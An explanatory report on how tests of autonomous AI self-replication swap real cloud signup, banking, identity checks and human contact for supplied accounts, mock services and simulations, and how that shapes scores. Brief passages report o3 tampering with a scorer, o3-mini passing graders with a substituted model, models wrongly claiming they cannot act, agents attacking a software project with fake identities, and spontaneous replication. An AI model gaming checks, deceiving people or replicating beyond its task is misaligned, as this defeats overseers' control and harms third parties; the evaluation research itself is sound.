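# How tests of autonomous AI replication replace cloud signup, payment and human contact

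## What a replication test measures, and why parts of the world are replaced

Autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining computing power, installing working copies of itself there and keeping them running without human help. Researchers test for it mainly because containing such a system would require finding and disabling every copy.

The tests are run on agents. An agent is a language model plus a program, called the scaffolding, that sends the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Much of what an agent would need to replicate comes from others, such as machines from cloud companies, cards from banks and money from customers. Evaluators seldom let an agent deal with real companies, banks or customers. Instead, they open the accounts themselves, imitate the bank, supply some money or answer the agent's emails in someone else's name. Because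 the test world is partly artificial, the score is hard to interpret without knowing which parts were replaced.

### METR's four abilities

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave a working definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" in its pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The definition requires four abilities. A system must be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The ability to change strategy is the "adaptation" in the name, and it matters at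 every other stage because without it a single rejected payment card would end the attempt.

METR deliberately left stealing the weights off the list because it wanted a threshold that would bound the risk even if the weights had already leaked. After a leak, the AI system doesn't need to steal the weights, and the people who hold them can fine-tune the model (train it further) to push its abilities towards their limit. METR (2024) kept this view in a later example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, where the instigator "can perfectly well be a human actor" who took the weights and set the model to work. A developer therefore can't discount a high score by pointing to good security.

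An agent can easily get a copy of a model whose weights are public. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy an open-weight model onto machines they had broken into. In some runs, the agent skipped the copying and downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, though nobody had suggested it.

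Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter tier of safeguards, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from that tier's capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

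### Buying computing power, step by step

An agent could break into other people's machines, use machines that someone had given it, or buy access to machines. Buying involves the most friction, meaning real-world obstacles between an agent and a resource, such as an identity check or a suspicious human. The table below lists the steps for buying in rough order, based on the public signup instructions of AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Google Cloud.

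| Step | What it takes | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | An email address, and a phone number that can receive a code | Email and phone companies |
| Account | Name, address, acceptance of a customer agreement, sometimes a CAPTCHA | The cloud provider |
| Identity check | A phone code, verified payment details, or documents | The provider, or a bank |
| Payment method | A valid card or bank account | The bank and the provider |
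| Permission to rent graphics processors | A quota above zero | The provider |
| Deployment | Copying the weights, installing software, starting the model | Nobody else's |
| Income | Someone who pays | Customers or employers; in cybercrime, victims |
| Renewal | A payment method that still works when the bill falls due | The bank and the provider |

Seven of the eight steps depend on a decision by a company or a person. The eighth, deployment, involves only the agent and a machine, and is the easiest to test without replacing anything.

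Real providers sometimes reorder or combine these steps. AWS takes the payment method before it sends the phone code, and activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. Google Cloud uses payment details to verify identity, which partly merges two steps. Banks often run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to confirm who a customer is before serving them. An agent that needs its own card would meet that check before it reached the cloud provider.

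Renting graphics processors, the chips that run large models, can require permission as well as money. The smallest set-up in the Palisade experiments used one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An agent with no money couldn't rent one through Google Cloud's free trial, which gives new customers $300 of credit for 90 days, because trial accounts can't add graphics processors or request a larger quota. Paying customers can request a larger quota, and Google Cloud reviews each request. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer called miend described automatic refusals despite a long billing history. The sales staff said they could do nothing for a personal project that was not part of an organisation. This single complaint doesn't show how often requests fail, but it does show that a human with a real identity and a working payment method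 can get stuck at this step.

After setting up a copy, the agent has to keep earning money and paying the cloud provider. Google Cloud, for example, suspends billing accounts when the payment method expires or becomes invalid. Even a correctly installed copy stops running if the agent doesn't have the money when the next bill is due.

### The four kinds of stub

A stub is anything an evaluator substitutes for a real obstacle. Most of the examples here come from METR's pilot, in which agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks.

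Evaluators can give the agent credentials for a pre-provisioned account, which they opened and verified before the test. METR gave its agents an AWS account for a task that required installing a language model on a rented server. The agent still had to choose and configure the server, but it did not have to sign up with Amazon or pass its account verification.

A mock service is an imitation of a cloud provider, bank or identity checker that the evaluator builds and runs. For instance, an imitation identity checker lets an agent attempt a know-your-customer (KYC) check without involving a bank. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a benchmark called RepliBench. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 lists passing KYC checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider among the benchmark's tasks, which are all simplified versions of the real actions.

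Seed funding is money the agent has at the start. In METR's phishing task, the agent's goal was to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. It received an email account and a debit card, so it could pay for web hosting without having earned anything.

The same task used a human stand-in, meaning an evaluator, actor or language model that answers in place of the person an agent tries to contact. Although the student was real and had agreed to take part, overseers intercepted any email the agent sent and simulated the replies.

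### Why evaluators use them

Some of the purchase route is hard to test live without breaking a rule. An agent has no legal identity, so to pass a real identity check it would have to use a person's details or false ones, and either could amount to fraud. METR counts cybercrime as a way of making money, but a test can't allow it against real victims. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets AISI's rules for people who build tests for it. It forbids them to encourage anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, and suggests mocking, simulation or a test of some harmless subtask instead. Terms of service are a further constraint, since an agent that signs up with a cloud provider has to accept the provider's customer agreement before it can do anything else.

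Until August 2026, harm to third parties was a mostly hypothetical worry. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

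The rate of 10 in 122 doesn't transfer to other tests, because this was not a replication test and, in some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its intended scope. But the incident shows that an agent with a hard goal and a live internet connection may turn to strangers whom nobody meant to involve, and a replication test with real signups would give an agent both. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

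Limited money and staff time are probably the deciding reason in many cases. METR wanted a protocol that a small team could complete in about a month on a few million dollars, and it listed computing costs and human oversight among the limits on how realistic tasks could be. Its pilot needed a person to watch each run and review many of the actions that had effects outside the test machine. Repeating a task multiplies this work, but one attempt is weak evidence of an agent's ability, because METR found that success can vary widely between runs of the same agent on the same task. AISI generally repeats each task ten times per model. Ten live attempts at a cloud signup would require ten new accounts, each with a possible wait of a day. Google's free trial is open only to people who have never had one, so ten attempts would need ten different eligible customers.

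Black and colleagues also ask that a given model's score not drift over time, and they advise builders to mock websites and services that may change, or to use static copies. If a provider tightened its fraud checks between March and September, a model tested in September could score worse than an older one tested in March only because the checks had changed. The drawback is that mocks and static copies leave out the changing fraud checks a real agent would face.

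The last reason is to isolate one skill. METR's agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers. If every task had begun with a signup, every score would have depended on that skill, and all the scores would have jumped together once models learned it. Kinniment and colleagues therefore left account creation in some tasks and supplied credentials in most, so that they could see how the agents did at other steps. Black and colleagues recommend more generally that each evaluation measure one capability, with nothing extraneous that might lower the score. This is reasonable for diagnosis, but it means that a good score on "set up a model on a rented server" does not measure whether the agent could have rented the server.

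### Capability and propensity

A replication test can measure capability, which is whether an agent can replicate if it tries, or propensity, which is whether it would try. Most of the tests discussed so far measure capability, and their designers work to keep propensity from affecting the results. When a model in METR's pilot refused a task, an overseer rewrote the refusal as a statement of willingness and let the model continue from there. One phishing run needed ten such edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

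Palisade excluded refusals from its success rate. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, refused in 77 of 124 runs. It produced a working copy in 9 of the remaining 47, which Air and colleagues report as 19%. The rate over all 124 runs would be 7%. The 19% figure is the better estimate of capability, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. Neither number measures how often the model would start replicating without being told to.

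To measure that, a test has to leave replication out of the instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes one such design. The agents work on a managed Kubernetes cluster, a pool of machines with software that starts and stops programs across them, and receive ordinary operational goals such as balancing load or keeping a service running. The researchers track how many replicas appear. Air and colleagues cite a similar study in which over half the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle load on such a cluster, so an attempt there is weak evidence that a model would set out to buy servers and leave the cluster.

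The term "self-replication" can mislead because AISI's definition includes the propensity to replicate, while its benchmark measures how well models perform replication skills. AISI defines the term as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". In December 2025, it reported that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

In a capability test, an agent that recognises a stub, such as a mock bank, can still show that it knows how to open an account. But recognising the stub may spoil a propensity test, because how an agent acts when it thinks the world is fake is poor evidence of how it would act if it thought the world was real.

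### Component tests and end-to-end tests

A component test scores a single step of replication, while an end-to-end test requires the agent to complete a whole chain of steps in one run. Black and colleagues recommend splitting long evaluations into subtasks and adding a single end-to-end task. RepliBench has only component tests, according to Air and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families, measured by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

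Completing a series of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If an agent managed each of the eight purchase steps 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete all eight in about 43% of attempts (0.9⁸). METR makes the same point about weaker agents, noting that one that succeeds at routine steps only 10% of the time is extremely unlikely to get through dozens of them in a row. Real steps are not independent, so an agent will do better than this estimate if it can retry after a failure, and worse if its first attempt gets its account banned.

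Some failures also occur between steps, so tests of individual steps can't find them. In Palisade's runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the agent that broke into the target machine then had to start a second agent to do the copying. The first agent gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs without a refusal, but the second located the model files in only 26% of them. The largest drop in success came at this handoff. Palisade's test ran from break-in to working copy and included no account, payment or income.

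## Supplied cloud accounts and credentials

The simplest way to let an agent skip cloud signup is to give it an account that is already set up. METR did this in its 2023 pilot, and OpenAI did something similar in 2024. In both cases, the agents still failed at the work that comes after signup.

### What the handover removes

Most of what AWS requires from a new customer comes from other companies with their own signups, such as an email provider, a phone company or a bank. An agent starting from nothing would have to complete those signups before it could apply for an AWS account. If a test supplies the account, the agent skips all of them, along with the AWS signup itself.

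The agent also avoids any fraud screening that the provider applies to new customers. The person who opened the account has a real name, address and card, has already passed the screening, and can answer any later questions from the provider.

An evaluator can also get the quota for graphics processors approved before the test starts, so that neither the wait nor the risk of refusal affects the score. Kinniment and colleagues write that staff setting up a task in their pilot might have to provide "a fresh AWS account with suitable EC2 permissions". EC2 is Amazon's service for renting servers.

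The form of the credential also affects how much the agent has to do. With only a username and password, the agent would still have to log in through a website and perhaps enter a second code from a phone. In METR's task of installing GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the agent's machine already had Amazon's command-line tool, configured with an access key and a secret key. The agent could therefore rent a server by typing commands, without opening a web page.

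### What the agent still has to do

The transcripts that Kinniment and colleagues published from the GPT-J task show some of the work that remains once an agent has cloud credentials. A GPT-4 agent first checked AWS for running servers and found none. It chose a server type, created firewall rules and opened the port used for remote login. When it later tried to log in, the connection failed because other users of its machine could read its key file. The agent read the warning, tightened the file's permissions and tried again.

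This is ordinary system administration. Nobody has to approve anything, and most mistakes produce an error message that the agent can act on, but the work takes many steps. The best of the four attempts ended with a relevant code repository copied onto a large server, which METR graded as a partial completion. The agent never got the model to generate text, which the task also required.

The agent also controls spending, since it decides how big a server to rent and when to turn it off. But METR's instructions for the GPT-J task set no budget, so an agent could have passed even if it rented a server ten times larger than it needed. Overspending had no consequence for the agent because someone else's card was on the account. An agent that had to pay for its own server could lose it by making the same mistake.

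The agents ran on GPT-4 and Claude, which they reached through the developers' APIs (interfaces that let one program call another). As a substitute for these models, they had to install GPT-J, which is far smaller than either. An agent copying its own weights would probably need more graphics processors, and so a larger quota. Supplying the cloud account therefore removes slightly more of the task than it seems to, because the evaluator only has to arrange enough capacity for the small model.

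### METR's pilot, by what each task supplied

METR built four agents from three models. Two agents used the version of GPT-4 available in March 2023, one used a pre-release version of GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The simplest agent could only run commands and write down its reasoning. The other three could also search the web, browse it through a text-based tool, and hand subtasks to new copies of themselves.

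Each agent tried each of the twelve tasks once, which makes 48 runs, and a person graded every run. The agents completed nine of them. Four of those nine were the easiest task, finding a password in the machine's own files. Five of the twelve tasks came with an account, a key or a card:

| Task | What METR supplied | Completed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a phone call | An account with Twilio, a service that lets programs place calls | 2 of 4 | One agent stopped looking for the credentials after one guess; another wrongly decided that they were invalid |
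| Install GPT-J on a rented server | An AWS account, with keys already configured | 0 of 4, one partial | One agent never considered a smaller server, one delegated the work badly, and one did not save its login key to a file |
| Fine-tune the open model LLaMA-7B to handle longer texts | An AWS account | 0 of 4 | One agent wrongly decided that it could not create a login key, one could not fix a failed server launch, one got stuck while browsing, and one gave up |
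| Write a new language-model agent | A key for OpenAI's API | 0 of 4 | Mostly coding errors; one agent gave advice instead of trying |
| Obtain a student's password by phishing | An email account and a debit card | 0 of 4 | No agent got a fake login page online |

All eight attempts at the AWS tasks failed, even though the agents started with a cloud account already set up. Signup was therefore not what held them back, since they could not have done much with an account even if they had opened it themselves.

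The Bitcoin task had no signup for METR to remove, because software can create a Bitcoin wallet on the agent's own machine without any company's approval. All four agents failed this task too. One created a wallet but then got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to reach the wallet's credentials.

The entry about the smaller server is harder to interpret. It suggests that the agent had tried to rent a larger one and failed, possibly because the new account had a low quota. If so, supplying the account did not remove every obstacle to renting a server. The provider's limits still apply to a supplied account unless the evaluator gets them raised.

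Supplying credentials also creates extra work for the agent, which has to find them and trust that they are valid. This caused both failures on the Twilio task. The Claude agent placed its call, got an "unauthorised" error code, and concluded that the credentials were bad when it should have checked its own code. Agents that delegated work often forgot to pass the credentials on. Claude also tended to object to using the supplied credentials at all, and METR's staff had to edit its reasoning to overcome this. An agent that had opened the account itself might have avoided some of these mistakes, because it would have known where the credentials came from.

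### The signups that METR left in

METR left some signups for the agent to complete. The phishing task came with an email account and a card but no web hosting, so the agent had to find a host for its fake login page. In the run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, the agent tried two hosting companies. It registered with an invented address at example.com, although it had a working one on its machine. It turned away from the first company after meeting a security check, and at the second it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. In a different run, the browser met a CAPTCHA and the overseer ended the browsing session by hand, so it is unknown whether the agent would have got past it.

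Models sometimes refused a step before trying it. In one phone-call run, GPT-4 wrote that it could not sign up for a Twilio account because it was an AI language model. METR calls this an "ability refusal", meaning that the model wrongly says it is unable to do something rather than objecting on ethical grounds. METR advised deleting such a statement or replacing it with the claim that the model could sign up.

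METR said that its agents often failed to create web accounts, which is consistent with all this, but it gave no failure rate. The browsing tool was also crude, turning each page into a long text list of links and buttons. METR had improved the tool by practising on four tasks, including buying a domain name and logging in to Gmail, and was confident that it could be much better.

Browsing tools have improved since 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, describes an agent that uses a visual browser and asks its user to confirm before it completes a purchase. If an agent with a text-based browser failed to complete a signup form in 2023, that is poor evidence that an agent of this kind, let alone a later one, would also fail.

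### OpenAI's Azure task

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two main tasks in the company's version of the test. In the first, the agent received API access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It had to load an open-source language model there and make it answer requests over the web. In the second, it had to build an authenticated proxy for OpenAI's own API, a program that relays requests to the API. OpenAI classed this as simple software engineering in service of fraud. Several smaller tasks covered one part of a main task or came with hints.

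GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials. In most trials it completed individual steps, such as creating the keys for remote login or logging in to a virtual machine. It then often spent a lot of time debugging simple mistakes, such as misusing an API, by trial and error. METR's agents had failed in much the same way on AWS a year earlier. In both tests the agent had the account and could use it for some steps, but could not complete enough of them in sequence to finish the task.

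An agent that scores 0 in 100 may still be able to succeed occasionally. If the trials were independent and equally hard, an agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Given ten attempts, the same agent would succeed at least once about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). This matters because an agent trying to replicate may be able to keep trying and needs only one success. The calculation is rough, since OpenAI's trials covered tasks of different difficulty. OpenAI's description of basic errors at each step is probably better evidence of the model's limits than the score of 0.

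The zero score also depended on staff reading the transcripts and overturning a few passes from OpenAI's automatic grader. In one of these trials, GPT-4o had started a web server with the correct interface but ignored the requirement to generate the answers with a language model. A program can easily check that a server responds in the right format, but a server can do that without using a model.

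### From a cloud account to a ready machine

By early 2025, OpenAI was supplying more. Its *o3-mini System Card* includes the full instructions for one task. The agent had to load Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. It also had to start a server that ran the model and answered requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. The agent got a Linux terminal and control of Docker on a machine with a graphics processor and network already running.

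No cloud account appears in these instructions. In the Azure task, the agent had an account but still had to get a server running and log in to it, whereas in the Docker task the server was already there. GPT-4o had usually managed steps such as creating keys and logging in, so the change may not have made the task much easier, but a pass would cover less of the purchase route. OpenAI did not publish the instructions for every task, so others in the set may have supplied something different.

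Among the models compared on the smaller tasks, o3-mini had the highest success rate at creating a Bitcoin wallet, finding an API key and running GPT-2, a small, old language model. o1-preview, from OpenAI's previous series of models, had the best overall score.

On the main tasks, o3-mini occasionally passed the automatic grader, both for the proxy and for the model server. OpenAI inspected all the passing runs and did not count them as passes because major parts of each task were missing. In several runs, o3-mini had installed an easier model in place of Mistral 7B. An agent that made this kind of substitution in a replication attempt would not have copied itself.

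OpenAI used the same example task and the same ready machine to test deep research, an agent designed for long investigations on the web. According to the *Deep research System Card*, the agent did significantly better than o1 and o3-mini on the subtasks. It did no better with web access, so OpenAI saw no sign that it was finding hints or solutions online.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 scored 40% on the replication tasks, and that a version without the safety mitigations scored 25%. Since the version with mitigations did better, refusals probably weren't what kept its score down. OpenAI described the 40% as "38% lower than deep research". This almost certainly means percentage points, because OpenAI used the same wording for a coding benchmark, where it gave the gap between GPT-4.5's 38% and deep research's 68% as 30%. Deep research would then have scored 78% on the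 replication tasks.

GPT-4o's 0% is not comparable with the later scores of 40% and 78%, so the three scores do not show a trend. OpenAI changed the set of tasks between cards, dropping one browser question after the o1 card and another after the o3-mini card. At least one main task now came with a ready machine instead of a cloud account. The later scores are also averages over tasks, so a model could reach 40% by always passing the easy tasks and never the hard ones.

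The 40% and the 78% also call for caution because OpenAI did not report inspecting the passing runs of GPT-4.5 or deep research by hand. When it inspected o3-mini's passing runs, it found no valid passes on the main tasks. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and deep research is more reliable because OpenAI made it within a single card. It is reasonable to conclude that deep research was much better than GPT-4.5 at this kind of work. It is unclear how often either could have set up a model on a server, starting from a bare cloud account.

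The replication tasks also had little influence on OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rated both o3-mini and deep research "Medium" for autonomy based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes.

### OpenAI stops reporting the tasks

OpenAI's system cards stopped including the replication tasks in April 2025, with the release of the models o3 and o4-mini. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) was the first under a revised safety framework, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The self-improvement tests consisted of job-interview questions, software fixes, OpenAI's own past code changes, freelance programming jobs and the reproduction of research papers. None involved setting up a model on rented or supplied computing power.

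In July 2025, OpenAI used a shorter version of the same list for ChatGPT agent, again without the replication tasks. GPT-4.5's 40% is therefore the last score on those tasks in this series of system cards. The timing fits OpenAI's demotion of replication to a research category.

Outside evaluators ran related tests on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI gave AISI early access to test autonomy, among other things, and METR had 15 days with early versions of both models. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning that o3 completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. Time horizon measures general ability on long tasks and does not replace a replication test, since an agent with a long time horizon could still be unable to get a cloud account.

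METR also found that o3 had tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts at a task to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code. METR counted such runs as failures. The false passes of GPT-4o and o3-mini could have resulted from incompetence, but a model that rewrites the scorer is a more serious problem for automatic grading. Any test that supplies an account and automatically checks for a working copy needs a person to review the runs marked as passes.

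### What the results mean for an agent with no account

Suppose an agent obtains a usable account with probability *s* and, once it has one, gets a model running with probability *d*. Its chance of doing both is *s* × *d*, which can't be larger than *d*. A test with a supplied account measures only *d*. If *d* is close to zero, as it was for METR's agents and for GPT-4o, the agent will almost never succeed by this route, however good it is at signing up.

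METR chose pilot tasks that were easier than real replication, so that an agent capable of replicating should have been able to solve most or all of them. Its agents solved only the easiest tasks, so METR concluded that they were far from capable of replicating.

A high score is much less informative. Deep research's implied score, taken at face value, would make *d* 78%. The agent's chance of doing both would then be about 70% if it could open an account nine times in ten, but about 4% if it could do so only one time in twenty. OpenAI's test doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

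Tests that supply accounts were therefore more informative in 2023 than they are now. Agents then failed at the work that followed signup, so leaving signup out hardly affected the conclusion. In 2026, agents tested by Air and colleagues broke into machines and installed working copies of a model on them. Once agents can do that installation work, the main uncertainty about the purchase route is whether they can get an account, which a test that supplies one doesn't measure.

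A low score applies only to the particular agent tested. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper bound on the risk from the underlying model, because someone else could fine-tune it or write better scaffolding. Supplied credentials also create extra work for the agent. If it fails because it can't find the keys or refuses to use them, the measured *d* will be lower than it would be for an agent using its own account. I expect this effect to be small compared with the difficulty of a real signup, but two of the four Twilio runs failed this way.

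In some scenarios, an agent would have a cloud account without signing up for one. METR's later protocol allows for a human who takes the model's weights and sets it to work, and that person could also lend it an account. Supplying an account in a test is realistic for this scenario, and a high score should be a direct concern for the developer.

An agent could also get an account by stealing credentials. A stolen credential comes with the owner's verified identity, payment card and quota, so for a while it would work much like one supplied by an evaluator. OpenAI tested something close to this on o3 and o4-mini in a simulated network of a small online retailer. The agent had to break into the retailer's web server, find the server's cloud credentials and use them to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. Neither model completed the attack unaided or with hints, but both often succeeded when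 OpenAI gave them part of the solution code. ChatGPT agent performed about the same a few months later. These results are from 2025, and the break-ins reported by Air and colleagues suggest that agents have since improved at the early steps.

An agent can also lose a lent or stolen account if the provider closes it or the owner notices the bill, and every copy running on it would then stop. To keep going, the agent would need a second account, and there might be nobody to provide one. None of the METR or OpenAI tasks described here required an agent to replace a lost account.

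## Imitation cloud, bank and identity-check services

A mock service makes the agent complete part of the signup process that it would skip if evaluators gave it an account. The agent fills in a form, sends documents or pays an invoice, and the evaluator's software responds in place of the bank or cloud provider. The more realistic that software is, the stronger the evidence a pass provides that the agent could complete the real process. So far, researchers have measured realism mainly for imitations of ordinary websites such as shops.

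### From a request to a score

AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. The clearest public accounts of how imitation services work therefore come from research on web agents, which shop, book hotels or look things up in a browser. *WebPageBench* (2026) describes one design. A task file holds the agent's instructions and the conditions for success. The evaluator opens a separate copy of an imitation site, such as a marketplace or a rail-ticket seller, and the agent clicks and types on its pages. The site logs what happens, and a checking program compares the log with the conditions and returns a pass or a fail, ignoring the agent's own account of what it did.

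An imitation identity check could work the same way. The evaluator invents a person with a name, a date of birth, an address and an identity document, stores the details in a database, and gives the agent the papers. The agent submits them through a web form. The evaluator's server looks up the name and returns "verified" if the other details match the database. The scoring program checks the log for that approval.

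In such a test, the evaluator decides everything that happens after the agent presses "submit". A rule that accepts any plausible date of birth would pass far more agents than one that checks the date against a record, and an agent might not be able to tell which rule the test uses.

The choice of grader also affects the score. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents 153 replicas of real websites. A script checks each run's final answer and any changes to the site's data, and a language model separately judges the run. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the sites through a browser, the script passed 87% of its runs and the judge passed 95%. For the older GPT-4.1, the figures were 26% and 38%. A script can reject a valid solution its author didn't think of, and a judge can miss a subtle failure. I would trust the script more for a mock cloud provider, since the main question is whether an account exists at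 the end.

Agents can also pass a test by a route that would not exist in reality. *WebForge* (2026) encrypts the data stored in its imitation sites and plants deceptive codes, so that an agent can't read the answer directly from the data. A replication test needs this protection even more, because its agents usually have a terminal. If the mock bank runs on the agent's own machine, the agent might find the database and mark itself as verified, which takes some skill but is weak evidence that it could open a real bank account.

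A language model can also simulate a whole service. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which a tool called Petri had language models simulate the entire scenario, so no action reached a real system. A bank simulated this way could respond to a request its designer didn't foresee, where a coded mock would probably return an error. But it might also accept a document in one run and reject it in the next, which would make scores noisier. AISI's August incident gave evaluators more reason to use simulations, whether coded or run by a model. AISI has since reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

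### Five respects of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a stub behaves like the thing it replaces, in the respects that affect success. For a mock cloud provider or bank, there are five:

| Respect | A simple mock | A real provider or bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A few clean pages, or a short list of commands | Many pages, with pop-ups, consent notices and CAPTCHAs |
| Decision rule | Compares the form with a stored answer | Checks outside records and looks for signs of fraud |
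| Memory across attempts | Starts every run from the same state | Can recognise a repeat applicant, device or card |
| Delay and later review | Answers at once, and the answer is final | May take hours or days, and may close the account later |
| An opponent who adapts | Keeps one rule for the life of the test | Has staff who change the rules when they notice abuse |

The five can come apart. A mock could copy a bank's website down to the last button and still approve everyone who applies.

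### Interface: replica websites against live ones

The best evidence on interfaces comes from studies that ran the same agents on live sites and on copies of them. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build "twins" of three real online shops, with the same products but invented names and contact details. Given matching tasks on each shop and its twin, GPT-5 succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the live shops and 72.4% on the twins.

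The close match in the averages hides some larger differences between kinds of task:

| Task | Live shop | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Find a named product | 100% | 100% |
| Use a filter | 67% | 76% |
| Look up the returns policy | 44% | 67% |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11% | 22% |
| Complete a long, multi-step task | 60% | 56% |

Filtering and policy tasks were easier on the twins, which Savadikar and colleagues connect to the twins' cleaner page code and shorter policy pages. An agent renting a server would also have to find rules in long documents, for example on quotas or billing, so a mock provider with shorter documents could make that step too easy. Long tasks were slightly harder on the twins, however, so an imitation can make a task either easier or harder than it is on the real site.

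Matched runs also had different outcomes 26.8% of the time. Some of this is chance, since an agent may succeed only once in two tries at the same task on the same site. Still, a pass on a twin is weaker evidence about a particular live task than the near-identical averages suggest.

*WebHarbor* found a larger gap. Its replicas include the 15 sites of WebVoyager, an older benchmark that uses live websites. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on the replicas than on the live versions of the same sites. GPT-5.1 had the largest difference, scoring 55.9% on the live sites and 74.7% on the replicas. The agents ranked in the same order on both, but with only four agents, this is modest evidence that replicas rank agents correctly.

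*WebHarbor* attributes the gap to replicas suffering less from changing content and restricted access. If so, part of the gap is a fault of the live test. About 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the websites had changed, and failing an impossible task does not show that an agent is weak. It is less clear that CAPTCHAs contributed much, because one of the four live scores also appears in a table that leaves out blocked runs. The comparison may therefore already exclude many of the obstacles in a real signup.

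The scaffold can affect a model's results much more than whether the site is a replica or live. On *WebHarbor*'s test set, GPT-5.5 passed 27% of tasks with a simple browser-based scaffold and 80% with OpenCode, a coding agent that also had browser tools. Even with a perfect copy of a cloud console, an evaluator could therefore badly underestimate a model by giving it a poor browser scaffold.

*WebHarbor* also reports that four versions of a small model with 4 billion parameters scored 1.8 to 4.9 points lower on WebArena, a set of imitation sites built by a different team, when they received a username and password instead of starting already logged in. Handling credentials therefore makes tasks slightly harder, at least with an ordinary login page. The comparison doesn't cover signing up for a new account, which is a different task.

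Replicas seem realistic enough to teach skills that carry over to live websites. *WebHarbor* reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning entirely on replicas scored 70.4% on the live tasks of a benchmark called Online-Mind2Web. The same starting model scored 67.0% when trained on live websites instead. This result would be hard to explain if the replicas' pages and buttons worked very differently from real ones.

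Replica sites need checking for faults. In a pilot of 26 sites for *WebHarbor*, 14 had broken or shallow features, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents that built the sites often overlooked these faults, but human reviewers found them easily. In a mock bank, a dead button could cause a failure that had nothing to do with the agent being tested. Money is less of an obstacle, since Savadikar and colleagues put the cost of generating a mock shop at about $60.

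Simple mocks also tend to leave out distractions. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticises simulated sites for offering few interface designs and a narrow range of interactions. *WebForge* tries to fix part of this by adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its sites. But a mock can also be harder than the real service. *WebPageBench* gives its sites neutral names and addresses so that a model can't rely on its memory of a famous website. In a real replication attempt, an agent could use what it remembers about AWS.

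### What live benchmarks leave out

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents each completed about 30%. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on another benchmark, WebVoyager.

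Xue and colleagues attribute this drop to WebVoyager's easy tasks and lenient automatic grading. They built a simple agent that searched Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of their own. Both benchmarks use live sites, so the drop does not measure the gap between imitation and live sites.

Scores from live websites are also hard to compare. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the highest score among 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web was 42.3%, from GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold. *WebHarbor* lists GPT-5 at 57.7% on the same benchmark, excluding blocked runs. The scaffold, the grader and the treatment of blocked runs can all change the score.

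Blocked runs matter most for replication, because websites use bot detection to keep out software like these agents. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on sites with strong bot protection when they built the benchmark in 2025, but *WebHarbor* found in 2026 that bot detection still blocked about 38% of the tasks. If the same share of the small model's tasks were blocked and counted as failures, its score would fall from 70.4% to about 44% (0.704 × 0.62).

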